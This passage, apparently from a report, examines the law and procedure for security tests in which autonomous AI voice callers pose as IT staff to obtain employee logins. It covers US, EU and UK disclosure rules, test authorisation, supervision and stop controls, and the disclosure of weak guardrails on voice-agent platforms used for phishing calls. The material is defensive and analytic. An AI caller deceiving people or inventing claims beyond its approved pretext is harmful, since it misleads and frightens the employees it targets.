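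A tester could try two arguments against this. One is that a conversation is not a "message", because the word suggests a fixed text. The FCC seems unlikely to accept that, since its 2024 proposal describes the duty as applying to artificial-voice calls in general. The other works only if the caller poses as the client's own staff. If the caller begins with the client's registered name and then claims to be from the IT department, it has named the company that ordered the call. But the tester's firm dials the number, so the FCC could require the tester's name instead. Neither argument would help a caller that poses as a supplier or a bank.

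The risk of an individual lawsuit is smaller here because most courts that have considered the question have held that recipients cannot sue under the part of the act that contains the identification duty. The FCC and state authorities can still enforce that duty, so a careful tester would not plan a service on the assumption that they won't.

The FCC could change this, because Congress gave it the power to exempt some calls. It has exempted certain delivery notices, bank fraud alerts and medical reminders to mobiles from the consent requirement, provided the calls are free to the recipient. In 2024 it proposed exempting people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice from both the consent and the identification requirements. The FCC has not proposed an exemption for security tests, but one could carry similar conditions, such as a signed order from the employer and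 a debriefing.

### McLaughlin and later changes

The FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices has less authority than it did when it was issued. In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in a dispute over unwanted faxes that district courts do not have to follow an agency's interpretation of a statute in civil enforcement cases. They must interpret the statute themselves while giving the agency "appropriate respect", according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That District Courts Are Not Bound By Agency Interpretations* (2025) quotes Justice Kavanaugh's opinion to the same effect.

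A tester facing a lawsuit can now argue again that a conversational AI is not an artificial voice. The argument will probably fail, because a voice produced by software is artificial in the ordinary sense. LexBlog calls the FCC's conclusion that AI voices are artificial seemingly "axiomatic". The decision may matter more for FCC interpretations that favour callers. For example, a court could reject the FCC's view that giving out a phone number amounts to consent, and a company that had relied on that view would then owe damages.

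US federal law still does not generally require a caller to reveal that it is an AI. In August 2024, the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose the technology at the start of each call, but the rule text of July 2026 contains no such requirement. Neither do the changes that took effect on November 25, 2026, as the law firm Wiley describes them in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls* (2026). These changes mostly let callers choose a single method for people to refuse further calls, provided that callers clearly disclose the method. The QUIET Act, a bill introduced in the House in 2025, would also require AI callers to identify themselves.

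Another proposal would loosen the rules. Reuters' *US agency considers allowing new AI political robocalls before election* (2026) reports that Club for Growth, a conservative political group, asked the FCC to allow AI-voiced political calls to mobiles without prior consent. The group compares these calls to the delivery and bank calls that the FCC already exempts. An FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order on the petition, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period* (2026). Even if the FCC granted the petition, it would not cover security tests, because they are not political speech.

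Some states have their own disclosure laws, but they don't cover security tests well. California's law applies only online, to bots that hide what they are to sell something or influence a vote. Utah's law, which uses the weaker form of disclosure discussed earlier, requires businesses to say they are using AI when a consumer clearly asks, but an employee who answers a test call is not buying anything.

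### Displaying a false number

The Truth in Caller ID Act, the federal ban on caller-ID spoofing, prohibits misleading caller information only when it is sent with the intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain anything of value. CustomsMobile's *§ 64.1600*, a copy of the FCC's definitions, extends caller information beyond the displayed number to "other information regarding the origination of" a call, which would cover a false name.

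A tester who displays the client's own number with the client's permission probably has none of these intentions. The tester's position is worse if the number belongs to someone else, such as a bank or supplier, because the client had no right to let the tester use it and the owner may get angry return calls. The act exempts law enforcement and callers with a court order but not security testers.

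The FCC may also make false names harder to display. In *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Robocalls* (2025), it proposed steps to make the caller information that consumers see more accurate. Phone companies would be responsible for most of these steps.

### Recording and transcription

Federal law allows a participant to record a phone call without telling the other side, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. Some states, including Nevada, where DEF CON takes place, require everyone on a phone call to consent to recording. Nevada's rule helps explain why the contest forbids recording.

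California's Penal Code bans recording a confidential conversation without the consent of all parties, and a separate section covers calls involving a mobile phone, whether or not they are confidential. The person recorded can claim $5,000 per violation. A tester can't avoid these laws by recording in another state, since California's Supreme Court applied them in 2006 to calls that a firm had recorded in Georgia.

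An autonomous caller posing as an IT technician could get consent to record by announcing the recording, and still keep its pretext, because companies make such announcements all the time. The announcement makes the call somewhat less realistic, since few criminals would bother. An employer can also tell its staff in writing that it records calls on work lines. This notice makes it harder to claim later that those calls were confidential, but it doesn't help with calls to private mobiles.

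Autonomous callers raise another problem that human testers don't, because outside AI companies process the conversation. California also bans outsiders from listening in on a call without everyone's consent. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal court in California let a case against Google proceed over AI software that companies used in their call centres. The plaintiffs argued that Google was an outsider because it could use the conversations for its own purposes. The court did not decide whether Google had broken the law, but the case is a reason for testers to run the speech recognition themselves or use providers whose contracts forbid reusing the audio. Turning off the tester's own recording would not remove this risk.

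### Whether EU law makes the caller admit to being an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are clearly informed, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. A tester that builds an AI caller for its own use counts as a provider. The act can also apply to firms outside the EU if their systems' output is used there. Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

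The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems but not this one. It also gave the makers of existing AI generators a few extra months to meet a separate duty to add machine-readable marks to their output, but those marks don't help a person on the phone.

Testers could look for an exception in four places:

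- **An obvious AI.** The duty does not apply if a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that the caller is an AI. A tester who wants the caller to pass as human can hardly rely on this, even though many ViKing participants said they suspected a machine.
- **Crime prevention.** The act exempts systems "authorised by law" to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. A contract with a client is not a law. The best case for a private tester would be a bank that EU financial rules require to undergo realistic attacks, but those rules do not mention AI callers, and permission to simulate an attack does not clearly include permission to skip this duty.
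- **Research.** Systems that exist solely for scientific research fall outside the act. This would probably cover a university experiment like ViKing but not a commercial test. A separate exclusion for testing concerns developers who are testing an AI system before its release, not companies that use one to test their employees.
- **Earlier notice.** Because the act sets only the latest time for telling people, an employer could argue that it told staff weeks earlier to expect AI calls. But someone who knows that any caller this month might be an AI still does not know that this one is.

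None of these gives an ordinary private tester an exception they can safely rely on, although the duty is so new that no court has interpreted it. The caller should therefore say that it is an AI.

This would not necessarily end the test, because the article requires the caller to reveal what it is, not whom it works for. The software could introduce itself as the IT department's automated assistant and keep the rest of its pretext. The human contestants who pretended to be bots at DEF CON in 2025 had little trouble with such an introduction. As companies use more automated assistants, this is also becoming a realistic pretext for criminals.

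Another part of Article 50 applies to cloning a real colleague's voice. The act treats convincing imitations of real people as deepfakes, and whoever uses one must disclose that the audio is artificial. That disclosure removes most of the clone's value in a test. The act also bans software that infers employees' emotions from their voices at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A caller that measured an employee's stress to decide when to press harder would probably break this ban, regardless of what it had disclosed.

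### Data protection

A test call collects personal data, including the employee's voice, answers and mistakes. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the client needs a legal basis for collecting it. Employees' consent is usually a poor basis, because someone who fears annoying an employer can't refuse freely. The client's legitimate interest in security is a better one, but the client has to weigh it against the employees' interests. A short call about a work login, with results reported by department, has a good chance of passing this balancing test, much better than a recording that a manager can use in a performance review.

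The GDPR also requires the client, when it collects data from people, to tell them who is collecting it and why. It allows some secrecy when a company gets data from another source, but not when it gets the data directly from the person. But the client does not have to repeat what the person already knows. A notice to all staff that the company carries out phone tests, who carries them out and what happens to the results should therefore meet much of this requirement, even if it gives no dates. No court seems to have decided whether such a general notice is enough for a deceptive call by an AI.

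The client also needs contracts with the companies that process the data on its behalf. A caller with ViKing's design uses four such companies. If they are outside the EU, the client also needs a legal basis for sending the data there. A colleague's voice is personal data too, so a tester who wants to clone it should ask the colleague first.

The American and European disclosure rules are almost mirror images of each other:

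| | Must the caller say who is responsible? | Must it say that it is an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | yes, at the start of every artificial-voice call | no general federal duty |
| European Union | staff need to know, but an earlier notice may be enough | yes, by the start of the conversation |
| United Kingdom | staff need to know, but an earlier notice may be enough | no general duty |

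### The United Kingdom

The client's permission matters more under British law. Fraud by false representation requires dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss, and a tester following a client's orders should have neither. Liability under the Computer Misuse Act depends on whether the person entitled to control access has authorised it.

The British ban on pretexting is broader than the American ones but easier for a client to lift. The Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain any personal data without the consent of the data controller, the organisation that decides how to use the data. An employer can give that consent for its own staff directory or customer records, but not for an employee's bank account, because the bank is the controller of that data.

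Britain has no equivalent of Article 50, and its special consent rules for automated calls cover only marketing. Businesses may record calls for certain purposes, including detecting crime, if they make reasonable efforts to inform the people who use their phone system. British data protection law still resembles the GDPR, so staff need a notice and the client must justify what it collects. A British employer that had prepared its staff and chosen the pretext carefully could therefore lawfully order an autonomous call that hides both its purpose and its artificial voice, which an American employer would struggle to do.

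### A test in California and Germany

Suppose a software company with 100 employees in Los Angeles and 100 in Munich wants an autonomous caller to pose as its IT support and ask each employee for a work login. The caller will phone half of each group on office landlines and half on private mobiles, and the tester wants to record every call.

| Permission or duty | California, office | California, private mobile | Germany, office | Germany, private mobile |
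|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the login on company systems | client | client | client | client |
| Consent to an artificial voice | not needed | employee | not needed for a non-marketing call | not needed for a non-marketing call |
| True name at the start | required | required | earlier notice may be enough | earlier notice may be enough |
| AI disclosure | not required | not required | required | required |
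| Consent to recording | employee, if the call is confidential | employee | employee | employee |
| Agreement of the works council | does not apply | does not apply | needed, if there is one | needed, if there is one |

The company can sign the first permission itself, and the rules of engagement would record it. If the login also gives access to a supplier's service, the tester needs the supplier's permission too.

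In California, the 50 mobile calls need each employee's consent to the artificial voice, but the office calls don't. Every call must open with the name of whoever is responsible for it. Because the caller is posing as the company's own IT support, it could give the company's registered name, which might satisfy this rule. If the FCC required the tester's name instead, all 100 calls would break the rule. The employees would also need to agree to being recorded, and a larger company has to give them a privacy notice under California's consumer privacy law.

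The 50 mobile calls carry the greatest financial risk. Using an artificial voice without consent on those calls could cost the company or its tester $25,000 to $75,000, and secretly recording them could cost another $250,000. The 50 office calls could lead to the same recording claim if a court finds that the employees could reasonably expect privacy.

In Germany, the caller has to disclose that it is an AI on both kinds of line. If the company has a works council, a body elected by the employees, it also has to involve the council. German law gives the council a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour, including software that logs who gave away a password. The council can go to court to stop a test that the employer starts without its agreement. Needing that agreement is also useful, because the council can negotiate limits on questions, records and punishments without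 every employee learning the date of the test.

Recording a speaker without their consent is a crime in Germany, punishable by up to three years in prison. The employer can't consent on the employee's behalf. Asking the employee for consent during the call is legally risky too, because GDPR consent has to be informed and the employee would believe the caller was a real technician. The practical choice is to store no audio, but speech recognition has to store it briefly, and it is unsettled whether that counts as recording.

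Testers need separate permission for the phone number they display. In Germany, callers may display a number only if they have the right to use it, so a tester may not display a stranger's number, even with a good motive. The company can arrange for the tester to use one of its own numbers.

Calling employees' private mobiles is hard to justify in Munich, even though the artificial voice needs no consent there, because the company collected those numbers for other reasons and can test how staff handle a fake technician by calling their work phones instead. The tester's location also matters. The TCPA covers calls by "any person within the United States", so a tester in California who dials a German mobile might need the recipient's consent under US law, although courts do not seem to have settled this.

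The company could run most of the test lawfully if it dropped the 100 calls to private mobiles and changed how it made the rest. In Los Angeles, a human tester could phone the office lines in an ordinary voice, without recording, and the rules on artificial voices would not apply. In Munich, an autonomous caller could phone the office lines as an openly artificial IT assistant, after the company had notified staff and reached an agreement with the works council.

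## How a penetration test is authorised

A client usually authorises a penetration test with three documents: a scope listing what the tester may attack, rules of engagement setting out how, and a signed permission. Most guidance on writing these documents concerns attacks on computers, so a client that wants the test to include phone calls has to adapt it. The permission covers only what the signer controls.

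### What the testing standards require

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) treats phone conversations as an ordinary way to test staff. NIST published the guide for US federal agencies, and other organisations can follow it voluntarily. Under the guide, every test plan should state what is in scope, who may carry out the test, the practical arrangements, how to handle sensitive data, and what to do if something goes wrong. The guide also recommends always involving lawyers in penetration tests. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions* covers many of the same topics for commercial testers, who should not start until the client has signed.

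Both guides also call for permission from suppliers that run part of the client's systems. PTES adds that testers should check for themselves that the client owns each target, in case one belongs to a hospital or a government agency.

For phone tests, PTES suggests asking the client for a list of numbers. Scarfone and colleagues add a list of exclusions, such as a payroll database too important to risk. A phone test might similarly exclude emergency lines.

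PTES says the client should approve every pretext in writing, because the lures that work best for criminals, such as sex and drugs, may be unacceptable in a workplace. It leaves the choice of pretexts to the client, so a client that doesn't want testers to use threats or bad news about a relative has to exclude them in writing.

The advice on timing does not work well for phone calls. Some clients want all testing done outside business hours, which protects their computers from disruption, but a test call has to reach people while they are working. A client could instead exclude the hours when its help desk is busiest.

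For access to data, PTES compares good evidence to proving that a vault door was open without taking the money. A tester can show that a file was accessible without opening it.

The emergency contact list should include every tester, their manager, and technical and business contacts at the client, with two ways to reach each person at any hour. Scarfone and colleagues say the plan should state who can restart a test after an incident. It should also explain how to handle employees who report the test as a real attack, so that a false alarm doesn't reach outside organisations. In a phone test, an employee is right to report the call, so whoever takes the report needs someone to ask whether it was part of the test.

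The guidance is weaker on debriefing. Scarfone and colleagues ask for a detailed final report on which tactics worked, but this report goes to the organisation, not to the people who were called. A client that wants those people to learn that the call was a test should add a debriefing to the rules of engagement. Under PTES, the client also agrees not to hold the tester liable for system crashes. That waiver binds only the client, so an employee whom the caller frightened or secretly recorded can still complain or sue.

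Accreditation adds a check on the tester's firm. CREST, a non-profit that accredits testing companies, assesses their procedures and publishes guidance on scoping, carrying out and signing off a test. An accredited firm still needs permission for each test. Its experience with networks is also weak evidence that it can safely run software that talks to people.

### The Coalfire case

In 2019, Iowa's court administration hired Coalfire, a security firm, to test its computers and buildings. *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026) gives the testers' account. The rules of engagement named the Dallas County Courthouse and allowed lockpicking. The court administration did not want the local police to know in advance, so officials signed a letter of authorisation for the testers to show if anyone stopped them.

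Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn went to the courthouse around midnight on September 10–11. KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) describes how they found a door unlocked, closed it so that it locked, and got in by slipping a plastic cutting board through the crack. Then they set off the alarm and waited. Six officers arrived and read the letter. A sergeant phoned one of the officials who had signed it. The official confirmed the job, and a deputy told the testers they could leave.

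They were still chatting with the deputies when Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived. He said the building belonged to the county, not the courts, and within minutes ordered his deputies to arrest both men. They spent about 20 hours in jail on charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools. A magistrate raised their bail from $5,000 to $50,000 each. She later said nobody had told her who had hired them, and that if she had known, she would have considered releasing them without bail.

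Body-camera footage supports much of the testers' account of that night, but it doesn't show what the contract allowed. Court officials told state senators that they had not expected anyone to enter after hours. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019) records their view that such tests needed separate approval, and that they knew of nobody who had requested it. The testers point to a clause allowing physical attacks "during the day and evening", which they say meant 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. Leonard also thought that using a tool on the door broke a rule against forcing doors open.

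The Associated Press (2019) reported that an outside law firm found that the contract was ambiguous and that the courts had supervised the test poorly, but found no ill intent on either side. The courts' IT employees had arranged the contract. Coalfire had drafted it from documents for a 2015 test, and none of the courts' lawyers had reviewed it.

Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass in October 2019 and dropped them on January 30, 2020. The testers then sued the county and the sheriff for false arrest and defamation, among other things. The defendants settled for $600,000 on January 21, 2026, according to the testers' lawyer in Diaz (2026), *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*.

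De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) say in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that the settlement confirms their work was authorised. The settlement suggests that the county did not want to defend the arrest before a jury. But the county did not admit liability, and no court decided whether the state courts could let testers into a county building. Breached.Company's *A Chilling Precedent for Cybersecurity Professionals* quotes the current county attorney promising to prosecute "to the fullest extent of the law" if there is a similar incident.

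### Who has the power to consent

The letter was genuine, and the official who answered the phone confirmed it. This showed that the courts had ordered the test, but the sheriff disputed whether they could order one in that building. Court officials had told Coalfire in 2015 that they did not control the courthouses, but they may not have repeated this in 2019. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that his company had not known how ownership was split between state and county, though asking the county would have settled the question.

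A phone test can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a client orders test calls to its help desk, which an outside supplier runs. Staff answer with the client's name, but the supplier employs them and controls the line. The client can permit an attack on its own accounts, but the supplier should also agree to have its workers deceived. A similar problem may arise between a parent company and a subsidiary, or between a brand and its franchises.

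Authority can also be divided within the client. An IT manager can plausibly accept a risk to work logins but may have no power over personnel records or how the company treats its staff. A phone test should therefore have approval from someone responsible for the employees, as well as from IT and a lawyer.

After the arrests, Iowa's Supreme Court required a lawyer to review every testing contract and the court administrator to approve it personally, with input from sheriffs and building security. Those steps would probably have prevented the arrests. The court also banned break-ins and after-hours entry. DeMercurio and Wynn reasonably object that such limits leave weaknesses undetected, since burglars tend to break in at night.

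McAndrew said that Coalfire would probably insist on telling law enforcement before future tests of public bodies. Telling the police about every office phone test would be excessive, but someone at the client should be ready to answer their questions, because an autonomous caller can't show them a letter of authorisation.

### Threat-led tests of European banks

The EU has a much stricter system for its most important financial firms. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), authorities choose which firms must undergo "threat-led" penetration tests, normally at least every three years. Specialists study which criminals are likely to attack the firm and how, and testers then imitate those attacks on its live systems.

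The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules. They follow TIBER-EU, a penetration-testing framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018 and has since revised to match DORA.

A small control team inside the bank knows about the test, but the staff who defend its systems do not. The financial authority approves the scope, and its test managers follow the work. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers report four weeks after it ends, according to DORA TLPT's *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*. Attackers and defenders then go through the attack together so the defenders learn what they missed.

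DORA also sets conditions for the testers. They need a good reputation, proven expertise, and either certification or a formal code of conduct. They must have insurance that covers misconduct and negligence, and an independent report on how they manage the risks of the test. The Commission's rules also require experience, including at least five years for an outside team's manager and two years for at least two other members. The largest banks must use outside testers. Other firms can use their own staff with the authority's approval, but must hire outsiders for every third test. A&O Shearman's *EU Delegated Regulation on threat-led penetration testing published in OJ* (2025) notes that the rules also cover the independence and competence of internal testers.

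These tests can include phone calls. TIBER-EU covers people and procedures as well as technology, and the Commission's rules require the testers' plan to set ethical limits for social engineering. But banks don't have to include calls, so a bank can complete the whole process without anyone phoning its help desk. A bank's approval also doesn't permit testers to target its customers.

Twelve weeks of testing would be far too long for a company that wants 50 calls to its receptionists, but two parts of the system would suit smaller tests of autonomous callers. The tester should have insurance against misconduct, and someone who is neither selling nor buying the test should be able to object to the plan. In a company without a works council, that person could be a lawyer or an elected staff representative.

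### Bug-bounty programmes

In a bug-bounty programme, a company invites outsiders to look for flaws and pays for useful reports. These programmes usually exclude social engineering. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has a model policy for federal agencies that covers both paid and unpaid reports of flaws. It lists phishing and vishing as unauthorised methods.

The exclusion makes sense because the invitation is open to anyone. The company does not know who will respond, has not approved a pretext and cannot tell its help desk which calls are tests. A researcher who phones employees under a programme with this exclusion therefore does so without permission, even if the programme allows attacks on the company's website.

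### What changes when software makes the calls

A human tester makes many small decisions that nobody writes down, such as whether to apologise to a stranger or end a call with someone who is crying. The rules for an autonomous caller have to spell out these decisions or leave them to a supervisor.

| Risk | Control |
|---|---|
| The caller invents a claim | a written list of permitted claims, rehearsals with volunteers and a supervisor who can end the call |
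| A recipient transfers the call to someone outside the test | the caller hangs up when a new person comes on the line |
| A number belongs to a stranger | the client verifies the list just before the test, and the software can dial nothing else |
| An employee reveals a real password | the call ends before the password if possible, the tester redacts any record, and the client resets the password |
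| One fault affects many calls | a cap on simultaneous calls and a stop control |
| The parties dispute what the caller said | a log, with a copy that the tester cannot alter |

Invented claims, like ViKing's made-up history of meetings, are hard to prevent. Rehearsals will expose common inventions but not rare ones. The rules should therefore define any serious departure from the approved pretext as an incident that stops the test until someone at the client agrees to resume it.

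Transfers are likely because a careful employee often passes a strange request to a colleague. That colleague may work for a supplier or be on the exclusion list. Hanging up when a call is transferred makes the test less realistic, since a criminal would speak to the colleague. A client that wants to test transfers can add the whole department to the list of permitted targets, but the software then has to detect when a call leaves that department. The caller should not leave voicemail, because anyone might hear the message.

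It is better to end the call as soon as the employee agrees to give the password than to redact the password from the tester's files afterwards, because by then the AI companies that process the call may already have received it. Ending the call early will slightly overstate the failure rate, since some employees would have given a false password, but the client hardly needs that precision. If an employee says the password before the call ends, the client should reset it immediately.

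A cap on simultaneous calls limits how far a fault can spread. If the software makes *c* calls at once, each lasting *m* minutes, and someone stops it *t* minutes after the fault begins, the number of calls affected is roughly

*c* × (1 + *t* ÷ *m*)

The fraud product CallFlow makes 30 calls at once by default. If each call lasts three minutes and nobody reacts for ten minutes, a fault would reach about 130 people, compared with about nine with a cap of two simultaneous calls. A faster reaction would reduce the 130, but not below the 30 people already on the line when the fault began.

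The stop control should cut the phone connections, not just instruct the language model to end the calls, because the model may be malfunctioning. It should end current calls and prevent new ones. The tester and the client's emergency contact should each be able to use it without asking the other.

### Supervising every call or only a sample

The main argument for having a person listen to every call is that some harm happens as soon as the caller speaks. If the software tells an employee that she is about to lose her job, a supervisor who is listening could end the call and explain. A reviewer who reads the transcript the next morning could only apologise after the employee had already had a terrible evening.

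Reviewing a sample also misses rare faults. Suppose two of 200 calls contain a serious invented threat. A reviewer who picks 20 calls at random has only a 19% chance of finding at least one of them. Raising that to 95% would take 155 calls, so it makes more sense to review all 200.

One reason to supervise only a sample of calls is the staff time required. Supervising 200 ten-minute calls takes 33 hours, or about four working days. This removes much of the saving from automation, but not all of it, since a human tester working at the pace Starlog gives, 20 employees in two days, would need 20 days to make the same calls. Supervision also reduces employees' privacy, because another person hears them make mistakes. A bored supervisor on the 150th call may also miss something that an automatic check of the transcript would catch.

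Automatic checks can run on every call, so they should at least supplement supervision. Whether they can replace it depends on the caller's record. If 300 supervised calls pass without a serious error, the error rate is probably below 1% (roughly 3 ÷ 300, at 95% confidence). But a rate just under 1% could still mean nearly ten serious errors in the next 1,000 calls. That might be tolerable for a caller that asks which antivirus software the company uses, but not for one that seeks passwords or poses as the personnel department.

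The record also applies only to the same model, voice and pretext. If the provider updates its model between tests, the count should start again. Most clients will never reach 300 calls on their own, so they should supervise every call unless the tester has a record from other clients with the same setup.

### The employees who never agreed

Employees have an interest in the company's security, because they can lose their data or even their jobs in a successful attack. But they have not agreed to be deceived, so the fairest arrangement is to keep the deception short and make sure its results can't hurt them.

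Scarfone and colleagues warn that targeting individuals can embarrass them, and that testers should use the results to improve security, not to single people out. The tester can do this by reporting results to the client by department, without names. In a department of three, the manager will still guess who fell for the call, so the tester should combine small departments into larger groups. Not punishing anyone is also in the client's own interest, because an employee who expects trouble for falling for a test call may keep quiet after a real one, when a quick report could limit the damage.

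If the debriefing has to wait until after the last call, a short test is kinder to the people called. With two calls at a time, 200 ten-minute calls take about 17 hours, so nobody would wait much more than two working days. The supervisor should still tell a person at once that the call was a test if they are upset or about to call the police.

Some clients do not need to deceive anyone. *Don't include social engineering in penetration tests*, a 2017 essay, proposes having an employee secretly agree to play the victim. This person hands over a login, and the testers continue as if they had stolen it. The client learns how much damage an attacker could do and how quickly its defenders notice, and nobody gets blamed for being fooled.

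This is a good alternative because it is often obvious that someone will be fooled. At the 6.5% failure rate in Keepnet's tests, the chance that at least one of 50 employees gives something away is about 97%, if each decides independently. A client that only wants to know whether an attacker could get a login has little reason to phone all 50. But the volunteer can't show whether the help desk follows its procedure for checking a caller's identity, and finding that out is probably the best reason to make a test call. A few closely supervised calls to the help desk may be enough for that.

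## Disclosing weaknesses and publishing tools

Someone who finds that a voice-agent platform will readily run a fraudulent caller has to decide whom to tell and when, and someone who builds such a caller has to decide whether to publish it. Security researchers have customs for both decisions, but those customs were developed for software flaws that a company can repair, whereas a platform that places a deceptive call may be working as designed.

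### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker of a product about a weakness before telling the public. The finder reports it privately, the maker prepares a fix, and then they publish the details. If the maker doesn't answer, or several makers have the same problem, a coordinator can step in. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, does this with funding from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It forwards the report to the companies concerned and, before publishing, shares a draft with the maker, the finder and "downstream" companies, whose own products depend on the affected one.

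A deadline stops a company from postponing a fix forever. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a weakness 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the weakness, or later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard. CERT/CC argues that without responsible disclosure, people who find weaknesses often feel they have to go public to force a company to act.

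Other organisations allow different periods. Since 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given makers 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 days for users to install the fix. Arghire (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* that the team will shorten this in two steps. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces a similar cut. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that this cut takes effect in 2027. The security company VulnCheck allows longer, but its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* rules out extensions.

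| Organisation | Usual limit | Exceptions and changes |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | shorter or longer in special cases |
| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 for installing the fix | 60 days from February 2027, 30 days from January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | in 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw |

The limits are falling because AI has made flaws easier to find. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and that criminals may well find the same ones. Attackers can also use AI to work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so the 30 extra days can create "a false sense of secrecy".

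The case for a short deadline is even stronger for voice-agent platforms. Anyone can open an account and see which requests the software will carry out, so there is little secrecy to protect. A platform can also change its own servers for every customer at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update, though it may not have a fix.

### Whether a product that works as designed has a flaw

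An ordinary software flaw lets an attacker do something the maker tried to prevent. A fraudster on a voice-agent platform uses it as every other customer does, by writing instructions, entering a phone number and letting the software make the call. The platform can't remove that ability without closing down, so it can only keep trying to tell fraud from ordinary business for as long as it operates.

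One test of whether coordinated disclosure fits is whether the company could fix the problem without changing what honest customers may do. Suppose a platform promises to check that customers own the phone numbers they display, but the check doesn't work. The company can repair it, and announcing the failure first would help criminals, so the finder should wait. But if the platform has never checked what its callers claim to be, the finder is criticising a business decision. Telling the company first is still sensible, because the finder may have misunderstood something, but the finder has less reason to keep quiet for months.

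Under VulnCheck's policy, the normal disclosure timetable may no longer apply if a company says it does not intend to fix a reported problem. A platform that thinks its product is sound would probably give that answer.

### The Retell AI note

CERT/CC applied the usual process to voice agents in its note VU#649739, *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* (Kriplani, 2025). The note covers Retell AI, whose customers can create human-sounding voice agents that run on OpenAI's models. Keegan Parr reported the problem to CERT/CC and also published his own account. Kriplani concludes that Retell's guardrails are too weak, so attackers could run large-scale phishing calls with little money or technical knowledge.

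CERT/CC notified five companies and published the note on November 24, 2025:

| Company | Notified in 2025 | Days until publication | Does the note describe its product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retell AI | August 29 | 87 | yes |
| Bland AI | September 23 | 62 | no |
| Lindy | September 23 | 62 | no |
| Vapi AI | September 23 | 62 | no |
| Synthflow AI | September 24 | 61 | no |

All five companies had more than the usual 45 days, and CERT/CC had not received a statement from any of them. CERT/CC publishes companies' statements even when they dispute its findings, so any of the five could have objected in the note itself. But a company may stay silent because its lawyers advise it to or because the message reached the wrong inbox, so silence doesn't show that it accepts the criticism or that it did nothing about it.

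The note is not evidence for or against Bland, Lindy, Vapi or Synthflow. They appear only in its list of notified companies, where CERT/CC gives their status as "Unknown". Kriplani names only Retell in both weakness entries in the note's data file. EclecticIQ separately claims that affiliates of ShinyHunters abused Vapi and Bland, but that claim has the problems described earlier and doesn't mention Retell's guardrails.

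Even Retell's status is "Unknown". Kriplani explains what attackers could do with the product but gives no test results and no number of calls or victims. The note is therefore evidence that a coordinator took the report seriously enough to publish it, but it does not establish that criminals have used Retell or that Retell is easier to abuse than its competitors.

The note also shows that this problem fits poorly into the categories for software flaws. "Excessive agency" normally means that software has more freedom to act than its task requires, so it may do things its owner never wanted. Kriplani writes that Retell's weak guardrails make the language model respond "in unexpected ways". But a fraudster who orders a deceptive call expects the model to deceive. CERT/CC aims to get a CVE ID, the standard reference number for a software flaw, for every eligible case it coordinates. Kriplani's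 record for this case has none, perhaps because CERT/CC did not consider it eligible.

Sonatype, a company that tracks flaws in software components, listed the problem anyway. Its entry, *retell AI* (2025), appeared three days after the note and describes a medium-severity flaw, rated 6.9 out of 10, in the code library that customers use to connect to Retell. The entry covers versions back to the library's first. But the missing guardrails belong on Retell's side of the connection, so customers can't add them by updating the library, and a fraudster would have no reason to try. An automatic scan based on this entry would mostly warn honest customers, such as a dentist who uses Retell to book appointments.

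Kriplani's advice not to give sensitive data to an AI voice agent has a similar weakness, because it can't help anyone who thinks the caller is human. The advice to developers is better because it includes having a person approve high-risk or high-volume tasks. A platform could require this approval for any new customer who wants to phone hundreds of people.

CERT/CC had not revised the note by September 2026, so it still had no replies. Meanwhile, Retell AI (2026) had announced in February that US customers with a business profile could display their company name on outgoing calls from their own phone numbers. Requiring a profile may deter some fraudsters, but the company name makes calls more convincing from any who obtain one. Retell AI's *Privacy Policy* lists government IDs and business registrations among the data customers may provide. Neither document is evidence that Retell changed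 anything because of the note.

### What researchers and toolmakers have published

Fang, Bowman and Kang, who built the callers that could use a stolen login during the conversation, kept their code private. They argue that secrecy keeps the code from criminals and lets companies such as OpenAI build defences first. The second reason would be stronger if the researchers had told those companies what they found, but they do not mention doing so in the paper.

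The researchers' program was only 1,051 lines long, and most of it handled live voice connections. Speech-recognition companies now give away sample code for that job. Besides short instructions for each scam, the researchers therefore withheld mostly code that any later developer could replace for free.

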